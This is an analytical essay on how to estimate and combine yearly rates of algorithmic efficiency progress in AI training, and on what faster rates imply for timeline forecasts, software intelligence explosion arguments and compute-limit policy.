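R = R0 + (A − R0) / (1 + (M/C)^B)

R is the score after reinforcement learning with compute C, R0 is the score before it, and A is the ceiling. M is the compute at which the score is halfway from R0 to A, and B sets how sharply the score rises. Suppose R0 is 20%, M is one unit of compute and B is 1. An old method has a ceiling of 60%, and a new one has a ceiling of 70%.

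| Target score | Old method (units) | New method (units) | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3 | 1.5 | 2× |
| 58% | 19 | 3.2 | 6× |
| 65% | never | 9 | no finite value |

As with the image-recognition thresholds, the gain rises without limit as the target approaches the old method's ceiling. The new method is no faster at getting halfway to its ceiling, so all of the apparent efficiency gain comes from the higher ceiling.

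An average over many tasks can't include an infinite gain. Leaving those tasks out makes the average understate what models have gained, and substituting a very large number makes it arbitrary. A median avoids part of the problem because it requires only ranking the gains and stays finite if fewer than half of them are infinite. For tasks that no bare model can attempt, Davidson and colleagues suggest comparing one agent design with another, which at least gives both systems the same tools.

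## Adding the parts without counting any twice

The usual estimate of 3× a year leaves out reasoning training, which was worth about 10× on some tests. Better training text gave up to 1.5× a year in small experiments, and savings outside the FLOP count gave perhaps 1.14×. Multiplying all four numbers gives about 50× a year, but that total is wrong because it treats the one-time gain from reasoning training as if it came every year. It also counts some of the benefit of better text twice, since the 3× already includes it, and mixes savings in chip time with savings in operations.

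### A procedure for the total

1. State the quantity. "The yearly fall in training compute for a fixed score on science questions" is specific enough, but "algorithmic progress" isn't.
2. Put every part on the same period, compute budget, measure of performance and reference model.
3. Divide out whatever an earlier part already includes.
4. Multiply only the parts that are independent. Where parts overlap, use a measurement of their combined gain.

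The third step depends on how the starting number was calculated. Most published rates are remainders. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) compares them to economists' measure of productivity, which credits technology with whatever growth labour and capital don't explain. A remainder already includes every improvement that raised the chosen measure, even those nobody has identified, so the only gains left to add are those that the measure or the data couldn't show, such as gains from reasoning training in a study of loss. By contrast, a total built from a list of known methods, like the 3,360× from the retraining experiments, omits the gains from any method not on the list.

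The compute budget matters because some algorithmic gains depend on having enough compute. In an extreme case from the same paper, capability is training compute multiplied by the quality of the algorithms, but only up to the point where quality equals compute. With 100 units of compute, raising quality from 10 to 100 makes the system ten times as capable, but raising it from 100 to 1,000 has no effect. A rate measured while budgets were growing may therefore be too high for a developer whose budget is fixed.

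Several estimates of the same quantity should be averaged rather than multiplied. Tadepalli pools four rates, including 2.7× a year for training language models, 2.5× for image recognition and 3.2× for the fall in the price of running a model, adjusted for hardware. The pooled rate mixes training with use, so it doesn't describe either exactly, but pooling avoids counting any gain twice.

*From AGI to ASI* (2026) estimates the annual growth of effective compute from three factors that can be multiplied, 1.5× for better hardware, 2.5× for higher spending and 3× for algorithms. The product is 11.25×, which the paper rounds down to 10×. The hardware and spending factors multiply to 3.75×, close to the 4× growth in training compute that the paper also cites. That 4× already includes better chips, so multiplying it by the 1.5× for hardware would count them twice.

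### A ledger that starts at 3× a year

Suppose we want to measure how much less training compute a large developer needs to reach a fixed score on science questions than it needed with its own methods three years earlier. During those three years, developers began using reasoning training.

| Step | Total over three years | Per year |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining improves 3× a year | 27× | 3.0× |
| Multiply by a reasoning gain of 10× | 270× | 6.5× |
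| Keep only the part due to training, 3.2× | 85× | 4.4× |
| Count 20% of extra compute for reasoning training | 71× | 4.1× |

A gain of 10× spread over three years is 10^(1/3), or about 2.2×, per year. If it all arrived in one year, that year's rate would be 30×, but the other two years would stay at 3× and the total would still be 270×. Applying the 30× rate to all three years would give 27,000×, which is 100 times too high.

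The third row follows from Epoch AI's finding that about half of the reasoning gain came from longer thinking. That half belongs in the total if only training compute counts and answers can be any length, but not if the comparison is between models that do the same amount of thinking for each answer.

Better training text doesn't get its own row because the 3× already includes the gains from text improvements that lower loss. Text that teaches new skills may need a separate row, but nobody has measured how large its effect is. Savings in chip time should be counted under costs.

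The ledger still doesn't follow the second step of the procedure, because the 3× comes from loss and the 10× from test scores. The ledger works only if a saving at fixed loss is also a saving at a fixed score. The result also depends on the test. Where reasoning doesn't help, as on some writing tasks, the rate stays at 3× a year. On a mathematics test where the gain was 40×, the rate would be about 10× a year.

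No one knows whether the two gains are independent, either. When researchers changed both the text and the training recipe, the combined gain was 15×, compared with the 44× expected from multiplying the separate gains. That is about 70% as large on a logarithmic scale. The same shortfall here would reduce the combined gain from 270× to about 50×, or 3.7× a year. But the two gains could also reinforce each other, because in the chess experiments reinforcement learning helped more after more pretraining.

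### Starting from a benchmark rate

A ledger can also start from the 6× a year in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* or the median of 16× in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*. Both rates come from the test scores of sets of models that include reasoning models, so they already include at least part of the reasoning gain. The table shows the result of adding the rest of a 10× reasoning gain over three years.

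| Share of the reasoning gain already included | Starting from 6× | Starting from 16× |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12.9× | 34× |
| Half | 8.8× | 23× |
| All | 6× | 16× |

The last row is probably closest to the truth. Dividing 6× by 2.2× gives 2.8×, almost exactly the usual pretraining rate, so reasoning alone could explain the difference between that rate and 6×. The match may be a coincidence, since the two rates cover different years and models.

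Epoch AI notes that none of these rates fully captures post-training, but this doesn't always make them too low. A rate based on benchmarks is too high when it leaves out post-training compute.

### One forecaster's combination

Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters behind the scenario *AI 2027*, estimated yearly algorithmic efficiency gains in *Recent and forecasted rates of software and hardware* (2025). Comparisons at a fixed score mostly gave him 2.5× to 3.5× a year on general tests and more than 10× in mathematics and programming. Comparing Alibaba's Qwen models at fixed compute gave about 4×. He excluded distillation because he wanted to forecast the most capable models, and he gave little weight to an estimate of about 10× a year for post-training. He settled on 4×, then increased its logarithm by a third to allow for methods that help more at larger scale, which gave 6.3×.

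That last adjustment may count some progress twice. It makes sense when a small new model is compared with a large old one that it matches, because such comparisons measure the gain only at the smaller budget. But the usual 3× figure probably already includes some of the Transformer's growing lead over LSTMs. Lifland says he is highly uncertain about the size of the adjustment.

One of his inputs also looks too high. He lists a gain of about 2.8× a year from Chinchilla to Qwen-14B. Chinchilla was trained with 5.76×10^23 FLOP in March 2022, and Qwen-14B with 2.5×10^23 FLOP in September 2023. The two models scored nearly the same on MMLU, so the compute saving was 2.3× in 18 months, or 1.7× a year.

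### The case for about 10× a year

Anson Ho made the best-known case for a higher total in a February 2026 essay for Epoch AI, where he guessed about 10× a year for all training compute. His 80% interval was 2× to 50× a year, which would compound to between 8× and 125,000× over three years.

Ho bases his guess of 10× on the agreement between several methods of estimation, not on a sum of parts. The methods all point to gains of several times a year, and he doubts that this is a coincidence. He also cites similar rates in computer vision, statements from AI companies, and the comparison of GPT-3 with gpt-oss-20b, which gave 2× to 5× a year. His guess is higher than most published rates because they don't fully cover post-training, which has become central to the best models.

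The agreement is weaker than it sounds, because the benchmark studies cover many of the same models and the intervals in Ho's collection run from about 1.1× to 300× a year. The evidence is also better for a gain of "several times a year" than for 10×. Going from 3× to 10× requires another 3.3× a year, or 37× over three years. If reasoning contributed 10× of that, other post-training and text that teaches new skills would have to contribute the remaining 3.7×. That is about 1.5× a year, which is quite possible. If the reasoning gain excludes the benefit of longer thinking, those other sources would have to contribute about 12×, or 2.3× a year, and nobody has shown that they do.

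Ho's own view has also changed. In May 2025, Lifland reported Ho's informal estimate that software accounted for about half of progress. Since compute was growing 4.5× a year, this implies that efficiency was also growing about 4.5× a year. Nine months later, Ho's guess for the yearly efficiency gain was more than twice as high.

### Methods that laboratories don't publish

Companies keep some of their methods and data secret, so totals built from published innovations are too low. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* acknowledges that it may miss less widely known improvements. Rates based on finished models include the effects of secret methods, if outsiders can estimate the models' training compute.

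Private advantages can be large. A commenter on Byrnes's essay, *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, points out that Gopher, a DeepMind model from 2021, used about a tenth as much compute as two public model families from 2023 to reach the same score on a common-sense test. Byrnes thinks better data could explain this, since Gopher's training data had about 20 times as much text from books.

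*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* measures such leads relative to small developers. DeepSeek used its compute 2.3 times as efficiently as those developers, and Microsoft 60.5 times as efficiently. These factors also include the benefits of published methods, good data and larger teacher models, so they aren't a measure of secrecy.

A company's lead over its public rivals raises its yearly rate of improvement only while the lead is growing. If the company is always five times as efficient as its rivals, its methods improve at the same rate as theirs. A lead that grew from nothing to 10× over five years would multiply the yearly gain by about 1.6.

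For the highest-scoring models, the same study attributes 80–90% of performance to compute, so secret methods can explain little of it. It compares Llama 2 70B with GPT-4.5 and estimates that the top models' compute grew nearly 5,000×. That growth looks too large if it starts from Llama 2 70B, which used about 8×10^23 FLOP by the usual rule. Multiplying by 5,000 gives 4×10^27 FLOP, about eight times the estimate for the largest pretraining runs. If compute grew less than that, better methods must have contributed more.

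### What Amodei's 4× includes

In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (January 2025), Dario Amodei recalled that his team had estimated algorithmic progress at about 1.68× a year in a 2020 paper. He wrote that the rate had probably sped up a lot since and guessed that it was now "maybe ~4x/year". His guess deserves some weight because he can see the methods that Anthropic doesn't publish.

The 1.68× figure is Hernandez and Brown's rate for image recognition and excludes gains from better data, so the change from 1.68× to 4× doesn't measure how much any single quantity accelerated. Amodei notes that the older figure left out "efficiency and hardware".

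According to Amodei, leading companies regularly find improvements, often worth about 1.2×, sometimes 2× and occasionally 10×. One 2× gain and four 1.2× gains in a year would multiply to 4.1× if they were independent.

It isn't clear whether Amodei's 4× includes better chips. He counts new hardware among the things that shift the curve, and later in the essay he treats the 4× as the yearly fall in the cost of training. If it does include hardware, and chips double in performance per dollar every two years, dividing by 1.41 to remove their contribution leaves 2.8× a year, which is the usual rate. Amodei discusses reasoning training separately, so its gain can be added to his figure. Including that gain of 2.2× a year brings the total to about 8.6× if the 4× excludes hardware and 6.1× if it doesn't.

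### Byrnes's much lower estimate

Byrnes thinks that changes to the learning algorithm since 2018, apart from the Transformer and the Chinchilla correction, have improved training efficiency by less than 10×, or about 1.3× a year. He attributes roughly 3× to mixture-of-experts designs, under 1.5× to five smaller changes from the retraining experiments, and 2× to everything those experiments missed. These multiply to 9×. A gain of 3× a year over the same eight years would be about 6,600×.

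Byrnes says he has never trained a language model, and his 2× for missing methods is a guess. The figure for mixture-of-experts may be too low for large runs. Using the 7× that Ant Group's researchers found at about 10^22 FLOP would raise his total to 21×, or nearly 1.5× a year.

His estimate also covers much less than Ho's, because he puts data, post-training, long passages and optimisation for hardware in separate categories. In his breakdown of GPT-2's falling cost, learning algorithms and data together account for 40× over seven years, or 1.7× a year. This is the fairer figure to compare with a rate that includes data. It is for a very small model, so the largest developers may well have gained more.

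### Hardware counted as algorithms

To explain how Amodei could arrive at 4×, Byrnes suggests that company figures may count the same improvement twice. He gives two invented examples.

In one example, a company uses 60% of its chips' peak speed. It buys more chips, and problems with the connections between them lower this to 40%. Engineers then bring it back to 60%, which looks like a gain of 1.5×. But if the company now has four times as many chips running at the original 60%, its training compute has grown 4×, which already includes the repair. Multiplying by 1.5 would count the repair twice and give 6×.

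In the other example, a company buys chips that can work with less precise numbers and adapts its training program to use them. Costs fall by a factor of 1.3. An outsider who tracks the price of computing would credit the saving to the new chips, so crediting it to algorithms as well would count it twice.

Both errors are easy to make, and Amodei's description mixes hardware with algorithms. But Byrnes has no breakdown of Anthropic's figures, so he can't show that the company made either mistake. An engineer may have good reason to call the work algorithmic progress, since the new chips would have been less useful without it. That label leads to double counting only when someone multiplies the result by compute growth.

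One objection is that Amodei might have meant only the current rate. Byrnes answers that the large improvements Amodei describes are frequent enough to imply at least 3,000× over seven years, because three gains of 10× already make 1,000×. That is 3.1× a year, so his argument counts as much against the usual rate as against 4×, at least for learning algorithms alone.

### The commenters' reply on post-training

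The strongest reply to Byrnes is that he leaves out some algorithmic progress. One commenter argues that instruction tuning and reinforcement learning can be measured as efficiency gains, because a much smaller model with this training can match a larger one without it. The commenter would also count synthetic data as algorithmic progress, since better algorithms produce it, and points out that the training tasks for reasoning models would be useless without reinforcement learning. If the commenter is right, dividing the credit between data and algorithms is partly arbitrary.

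Byrnes doesn't deny that these changes matter. He says they have little bearing on the two claims he is disputing, because Ho and colleagues measured loss and Amodei discussed reasoning training separately. That answer works for those claims, but it doesn't justify using his 1.3× as the total gain, since post-training gains often have a compute equivalent.

They also disagree about distillation. The commenter sees it as a one-time gain, after which small models improve only as fast as large ones. Byrnes answers that each new teacher is better than the last, so students of a given size keep improving too. Both views can be true, but then the student's later gains come from the teacher's progress, and multiplying the student's gains by the teacher's would count that progress twice.

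Byrnes heavily revised the essay on 9 February 2026. He raised his estimate for learning algorithms from 3–5× to 10×, partly because commenters listed methods in recent Chinese models that the retraining experiments hadn't tested. Gundlach replied that the newer methods were outside the period he studied. Byrnes also gave long passages their own category and added examples of better data. He distinguished optimisation that speeds up a fixed setup from optimisation that only keeps utilisation steady as systems grow, which could look like no progress from outside. The revision doubled or tripled his total but raised the yearly rate only from about 1.2× to 1.3×, so it didn't bring him much closer to Ho's estimate.

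### Which way each omission pushes a published rate

In this table, "down" means the problem makes a published rate too low, and "up" means too high. Several of the sizes come from small experiments or worked examples, so they can't simply be multiplied together as corrections.

| Omission or error | Rates affected | Direction | Size, where known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gains from post-training left out | Based on loss | Down | About 10× once for early reasoning models, or 3.2× without longer thinking |
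| Training data held fixed | ImageNet, retraining experiments, speedrun | Down | 1.26× to 1.51× a year at small scale |
| Unpublished or untested methods | Totals built from known methods | Down | Unknown |
| Savings outside the FLOP count | All, if read as cost | Down | 1.14× a year by one rough estimate |
| Small test runs | Retraining experiments, if applied to large developers | Down | The Transformer's lead grew from 7.9× to 29× within the experiments |
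| Compute for post-training left out | Based on benchmarks | Up | Under 1.2× in total for early reasoning models, more for some later ones |
| Training aimed at the tests | Based on benchmarks | Up | Could turn a true 4× a year into 6× |
| Following only the most efficient models | Catch-up rates, if read as typical progress | Up | Roughly 7× to 90× a year, against 3.5× for shared progress |
| Teacher's compute left out | Any that include distilled models, if read as total cost | Up | 10× instead of 2.3× in a worked example |
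| Longer answers | Based on benchmarks, if read as total cost | Up | About half of the early reasoning gain |
| Wasteful reference run | ImageNet | Up | 44× instead of 30× |
| Very old reference model | Measured against LSTMs, if applied to current methods | Up | 63% a year instead of 0% in one example |
| Overlapping gains multiplied | Totals built from parts | Usually up | 44× instead of 15× for text and recipes |
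| Hardware or restored utilisation counted as algorithms | Possibly company figures | Up | 1.3× and 1.5× in invented examples |
| One-time gain read as a yearly rate | Post-training totals | Up | 10× instead of 2.2× a year over three years |
| Developers' compute related to their methods | Regressions on published models | Either way | An estimated 3× could really be 1.4× to 6.4× in the illustration |
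| Choice of threshold | Measured at a fixed score | Either way | 2.9× to 4.7× a year for most ImageNet thresholds |
| Wrong or missing compute figures | Catch-up rates | Either way | Over one month, a twofold error changes the yearly rate about 4,000-fold |

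## What a higher rate changes in a forecast

Forecasters use the algorithmic rate mainly to estimate when effective compute will reach a given level. If training compute grows 5× a year and algorithmic efficiency grows g-fold a year, a thousandfold rise in effective compute takes ln 1,000 / ln(5 × g) years.

| Algorithmic rate | Growth of effective compute | Years to 1,000×, compute growing 5× a year | Years to 1,000×, compute constant |
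|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6× | 8× | 3.3 | 14.7 |
| 3× | 15× | 2.6 | 6.3 |
| 10× | 50× | 1.8 | 3.0 |

While compute is growing this fast, raising the rate from 3× to 10× brings the date forward by only about nine months, compared with more than three years if compute is constant.

A higher rate brings a date forward only if the target is a fixed amount of effective compute. Many forecasts instead extend the trend in ability, for example by expecting as much progress in the next two years as in the last two. With compute growing 5× a year, the last two years multiplied effective compute by 225 if methods improved 3× a year, and by 2,500 if they improved 10× a year. If both trends continue, repeating that progress takes two years at either rate. The rate matters to such a forecast mostly if compute growth slows. If compute stopped growing and methods kept improving at the same pace, repeating the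 progress would take 4.9 years at 3× and 3.4 years at 10×.

### The biological-anchors forecast

Ajeya Cotra's 2020 forecast did have a fixed target. *Biological Anchors*, an essay by the blogger Scott Alexander, explains that her method starts with the amount of computation a human brain does and estimates how much computation would be needed to train a neural network of that size with current methods. Cotra combined several such guesses, including one based on all the computation done by brains over evolutionary history. She then estimated when developers could afford that much, allowing for cheaper chips, higher spending and better algorithms. The forecast centred on the early 2050s.

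For algorithms, Cotra started from Hernandez and Brown's halving time of 16 months and from a colleague's reading of Grace's review, which suggested 13 to 36 months. She lengthened the halving time to 2.6 years, an efficiency gain of about 1.3× a year, because researchers could tune their methods directly to narrow tests like ImageNet but not to a system that didn't exist yet. Such a system might also need separate advances in vision, language and movement. Cotra said she had spent less time on this than on any other main input.

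In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), Alexander argues that this input caused most of the forecast's error. He contrasts the assumed 30% a year with a measured 200%, the usual 3×. He thinks correcting this input alone would have brought the forecast very close to current expectations.

A rough calculation supports him, though less strongly. Alexander puts the distance to cover at about twelve powers of ten. His growth rates come mainly from John Crox's *Takeoff speeds update crunch time* (2025), which updates a related model by Tom Davidson. According to Crox, Davidson's model assumed that effective compute would grow about 2.5× a year, while Epoch AI's data imply about 12×. If algorithms account for 1.3× of the first figure and 3× of the second, physical compute accounts for 1.9× and 4×.

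| Rates used from 2020 | Growth of effective compute | Date of a trillionfold rise |
|---|---|---|
| As assumed | 2.5× | 2050 |
| Only algorithms corrected | 5.8× | 2036 |
| Only physical compute corrected | 5.2× | 2037 |
| Both corrected | 12× | 2031 |

Correcting the algorithmic rate first removes 14 of the 19 years, but correcting it last removes only about 6. The low algorithmic rate was a large error, but the forecast also underestimated the growth of physical compute by a similar factor. Alexander gives a smaller gap in total growth, with 3.6× expected and 10.7× measured. On a logarithmic scale, algorithms would account for about three quarters of the shortfall using Alexander's totals, compared with about half using Crox's.

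Alexander also cites 2030 as the recalculated date that Davidson's model gives with Epoch AI's numbers. By Crox's account, the new growth rates move full automation of the economy only from 2040 to late 2034. The rest of the shift to 2030 comes from cutting the effective compute needed for full automation from 10^36 to 2×10^32 FLOP, because Crox judged that AI systems in 2024 could already do about 2.5% of AI research tasks.

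It's also possible that the late date didn't depend much on the algorithmic rate. A date in the 2030s would have seemed extreme in 2020, so a forecaster who got one might have looked again at the other inputs and found reasons to change them. Those inputs could plausibly have been changed a lot. When Cotra moved her date to about 2040 in 2022, she gave several reasons, and none of them was simply a higher algorithmic rate. Nobody can test what she would have done in 2020, but the evidence available then leaves less need to explain her rate by deliberate or unconscious tuning. She knew of only two systematic studies, and even Hernandez and Brown's unadjusted rate of 1.68× a year would have moved the date in the table only from 2050 to 2044.

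The forecast's narrow range is harder to excuse. It gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as those many forecasters now consider most likely. Alexander quotes Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, who had blamed the narrow range on the use of single values for inputs such as algorithmic efficiency. Varying the rate of efficiency gains from 1.3× to 3× would have spread the date in the table over 14 years, even with every other input fixed.

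### When AI does the research

The algorithmic rate has a different role in forecasts of what happens once AI systems can do AI research, because better software would then provide more or smarter AI researchers, who would improve the software further. Forecasters call this a software intelligence explosion if each improvement comes faster than the last, even without more chips. In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) argue that this feedback could be strong enough to overcome the growing difficulty of finding new ideas.

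Whether it is depends on the returns to research effort, r, which is the number of doublings of efficiency that follow one doubling of cumulative research:

r = ln(yearly growth of efficiency) / ln(yearly growth of research effort)

If doubling all the research ever done also doubles efficiency, r is 1. If it quadruples efficiency, r is 2.

In the simplest model, the number of AI researchers is proportional to software efficiency. Each doubling of efficiency then doubles the research done per month, but the next doubling also needs more research. With r = 1, the two effects cancel. In general, each doubling takes 2^((1 − r)/r) times as long as the one before. The table assumes that the first doubling takes four months.

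| r | First doubling | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4 months | 8 | 16 | 32 |
| 1 | 4 months | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 2 | 4 months | 2.8 | 2 | 1.4 |

AI's improvement of AI accelerates when r is above 1 and slows, without stopping, when r is below 1. With r = 2, infinitely many doublings would fit into about 14 months, which is impossible. Ho and Whitfill point out in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* that experiments take time to finish and some discoveries have to come in sequence, however many researchers there are. The threshold of 1 is therefore more useful for judging whether progress would speed up than for predicting how far it would go.

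Ho and Whitfill estimated r in two ways. The first used the number of published papers as a measure of research effort, and gave central estimates above 1 for image recognition, reinforcement learning and language models. All three estimates are very uncertain, although the whole 90% interval for language models is above 1. But a count of papers on language leaves out ideas from other fields, such as residual connections, which came to the Transformer from image recognition.

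The second estimate uses OpenAI's spending on compute and its staff numbers since late 2022. In natural logarithms, compute grew by 1.3 a year and staff by 0.85. Ho and Whitfill gave compute a weight of 0.67, roughly its share of research spending, so research effort grew by 0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85 = 1.15 a year. With efficiency growing by 1.1, or 3× a year, r is 1.1/1.15 = 0.96. Including academic research, which probably grew more slowly, would lower the growth of research effort and raise r.

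Replacing 3× with 10× changes only the top of the fraction, where the logarithm rises from 1.10 to 2.30. This raises r by a factor of 2.1, to about 2.0, which moves the estimate from just below the threshold to well above it. In his essay for Epoch AI, Ho expects the change to raise estimates "several-fold", but the increase here is smaller because the yearly rate enters as a logarithm.

The factor of 2.1 applies only if the growth of research effort stays the same. Ho isn't sure how fast progress was before post-training became important. If progress reached 10× a year only recently, forecasters have to divide by the growth of research effort in those recent years. Using an average over a longer period could make r too high, because budgets may have grown more slowly in the earlier years.

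### Gains that research alone didn't produce

All these estimates attribute the whole efficiency gain to research. But part of that gain came from using more compute, which by definition grows little during a software-only explosion.

Compute matters first for experiments. If the number of chips is fixed, more AI researchers have to share them. In Ho and Whitfill's baseline formula, research effort then grows only through the part that depends on labour, about a third, so r is divided by three. Their OpenAI estimate falls from 0.96 to 0.32, and all their estimates fall below 1. With an efficiency gain of 10× a year, the OpenAI estimate would be 0.67, and raising it to 1 would take a gain of about 30× a year.

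The size of training runs also matters because a method's advantage can grow with compute without any new discovery, as the experiments with LSTMs and Transformers suggest. Ho argues that existing models of the feedback loop ignore this and therefore overstate the returns to research. In an essay on data bottlenecks, Forethought considers the case where algorithmic progress would be half as fast if training compute were constant. That would halve r, which Forethought thinks could plausibly prevent an explosion.

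| Assumption added | r from the OpenAI estimate |
|---|---|
| Efficiency improves 3× a year | 0.96 |
| Efficiency improves 10× a year instead | 2.0 |
| Half of that progress depended on larger training runs | 1.0 |
| The compute for experiments is also fixed | 0.33 |

The correction for a faster rate and the correction for larger training runs almost cancel. The "half" is only an illustration, and the true share could be much larger or smaller. In small-scale tests, changes to the Transformer since 2017 gave a developer who already used Transformers a gain of less than 1.2× a year, excluding data and several other improvements. Putting 1.2× into the same calculation gives an r of only 0.16, even before accounting for fixed experiment compute.

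Better data could weaken the argument from training compute. Ho points out that models improved in the year before he wrote even though training compute didn't grow much. Better data explains this more easily than scale-dependent algorithms do. AI researchers might be able to build better training tasks without larger runs, though Forethought expects this to become harder once the data has to surpass what human experts can produce. But if this makes every later improvement take, say, 50% longer, an explosion would be delayed without any change in r, and each improvement could still take less time than the one before.

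Future methods may also differ from past ones. In its essay on scale-dependent algorithms, Forethought suggests that larger training runs may make new kinds of improvement possible. If an explosion began when developers could train with 10^32 FLOP, they might find many methods that don't work at 10^27. Past progress at fixed compute would then be a poor guide, and the true r could be higher than these estimates.

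After looking into the evidence, Ho thinks a software intelligence explosion is less likely than he did before. He reasons that large gains at constant training compute are probably hard to find, since otherwise researchers would already have found them. He still gives about a 15% chance to an extreme case in which software efficiency improves 100,000-fold in a year. This seems a reasonable reading of weak evidence. A rate of 10× a year makes an explosion more likely only to the extent that the gain came from research rather than more compute.

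### Limits on the size of training runs

Faster algorithmic progress weakens any fixed legal limit on training compute and requires governments enforcing one to monitor smaller groups of chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) gives the example of a training run that needed 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips in 2022. With algorithmic progress of 3× a year, the same run would need only about 1,000 two years later.

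The table extends the example to other rates. The last column shows how long it would take for a run of 10^24 FLOP to match what once needed 10^26.

| Yearly saving | Chips needed after two years | Years until 10^24 FLOP does the work of 10^26 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.6× | 3,900 | 9.8 |
| 3× | 1,100 | 4.2 |
| 10× | 100 | 2.0 |
| 20× | 25 | 1.5 |

Smaller runs are also easier to hide. Scher and Thiergart estimate that 5,000 H100s draw about 6 megawatts, as much as 5,500 American homes, and doubt that inspectors could find such a site by its power use. A run that takes 100,000 chips today would fit into a site of that size after 2.7 years if efficiency grows 3× a year, or after 1.3 years if it grows 10×. Developers might not have to wait, because they are learning to spread one training run over many sites.

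A government that wants to prevent anyone from reaching a particular dangerous ability has to keep lowering the limit. If it cares only about the most capable models at any given time, Scher and Thiergart think it may be enough to watch the developers with the most compute, since they benefit from better methods too.

Scale-dependent gains make a limit more effective than the table suggests. The usual rates come from years when training runs were growing, and a limit would stop that growth. At the 13-month doubling time that Forethought gives for a constant 10^18 FLOP, it would take about 7 years for 10^24 FLOP to match the results that initially required 10^26, compared with 4 years at 3× a year. Even that may be too fast, since the switch from LSTMs to Transformers was a one-time gain.

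Forethought discusses a proposed international agreement that would limit training runs to 10^24 FLOP. The agreement would also restrict research into better algorithms, because its drafters expected the compute needed for a given ability to fall 3× a year. If much of that fall depends on growing compute, the case for restricting research is weaker.

Capped training runs could still improve quickly in two ways. Careful filtering of training text helps most at small budgets, so its benefit wouldn't disappear under a limit. Developers could also distill larger models that existed before the limit took effect. But if the limit applied worldwide, they would get no larger models to distill, so this source of improvement should eventually run out.

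The opposite policy, holding back algorithms while compute keeps growing, looks less promising because larger training runs make scale-dependent methods easier to notice. Forethought's example is *AI 2040*, a proposal that would slow algorithmic progress while the largest runs grew from 10^26 FLOP to 10^32 in 2035. If nobody had invented the Transformer, even a badly built one might now be 100 times as efficient as an LSTM instead of 1,000 times, and researchers would almost certainly notice it.

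### Which rate each use needs

| Question | Rate needed | Best available figure |
|---|---|---|
| When can other developers afford an existing ability? | Catch-up | Median of 16× a year, overall estimate of 20× (2× to 200×) |
| How fast must a legal limit fall to keep blocking that ability? | Catch-up, for runs at the limit | The same while larger models keep appearing, probably less under a worldwide limit |
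| What will the most advanced models be able to do? | Frontier | Roughly 3× to 10× a year, with no direct measurement |
| Can AI research speed itself up without more chips? | Progress at fixed compute | About 1.9× a year at 10^18 FLOP, mostly from one past change of design |

The catch-up figures come from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, and using them for the wrong question can cause large errors. If catch-up progress is 20× a year and frontier progress is 3×, a regulator who lowers a compute limit by 3× a year will have reduced it 9-fold after two years, while the compute needed for a given ability will have fallen 400-fold. Developers could then reach that ability with a training run 44 times smaller than the limit. Conversely, a forecaster who applies 20× to the most advanced models would expect effective compute to rise a thousandfold in 1.5 years instead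 of 2.6.

Forecasting self-improvement takes more than a good estimate of training efficiency at fixed compute, because the number of AI researchers that a given set of chips can support depends on the compute needed to run a model, not to train it. Under balanced scaling, the compute needed to run a model falls only with the square root of the compute needed to train it, so each doubling of training efficiency adds half a doubling of researchers. In the simple model above, r would then have to exceed 2, not 1, for progress to accelerate. The threshold would be lower if each AI researcher also became more capable, but Ho and Whitfill note that there is very little data on how much research a smarter AI would get done.
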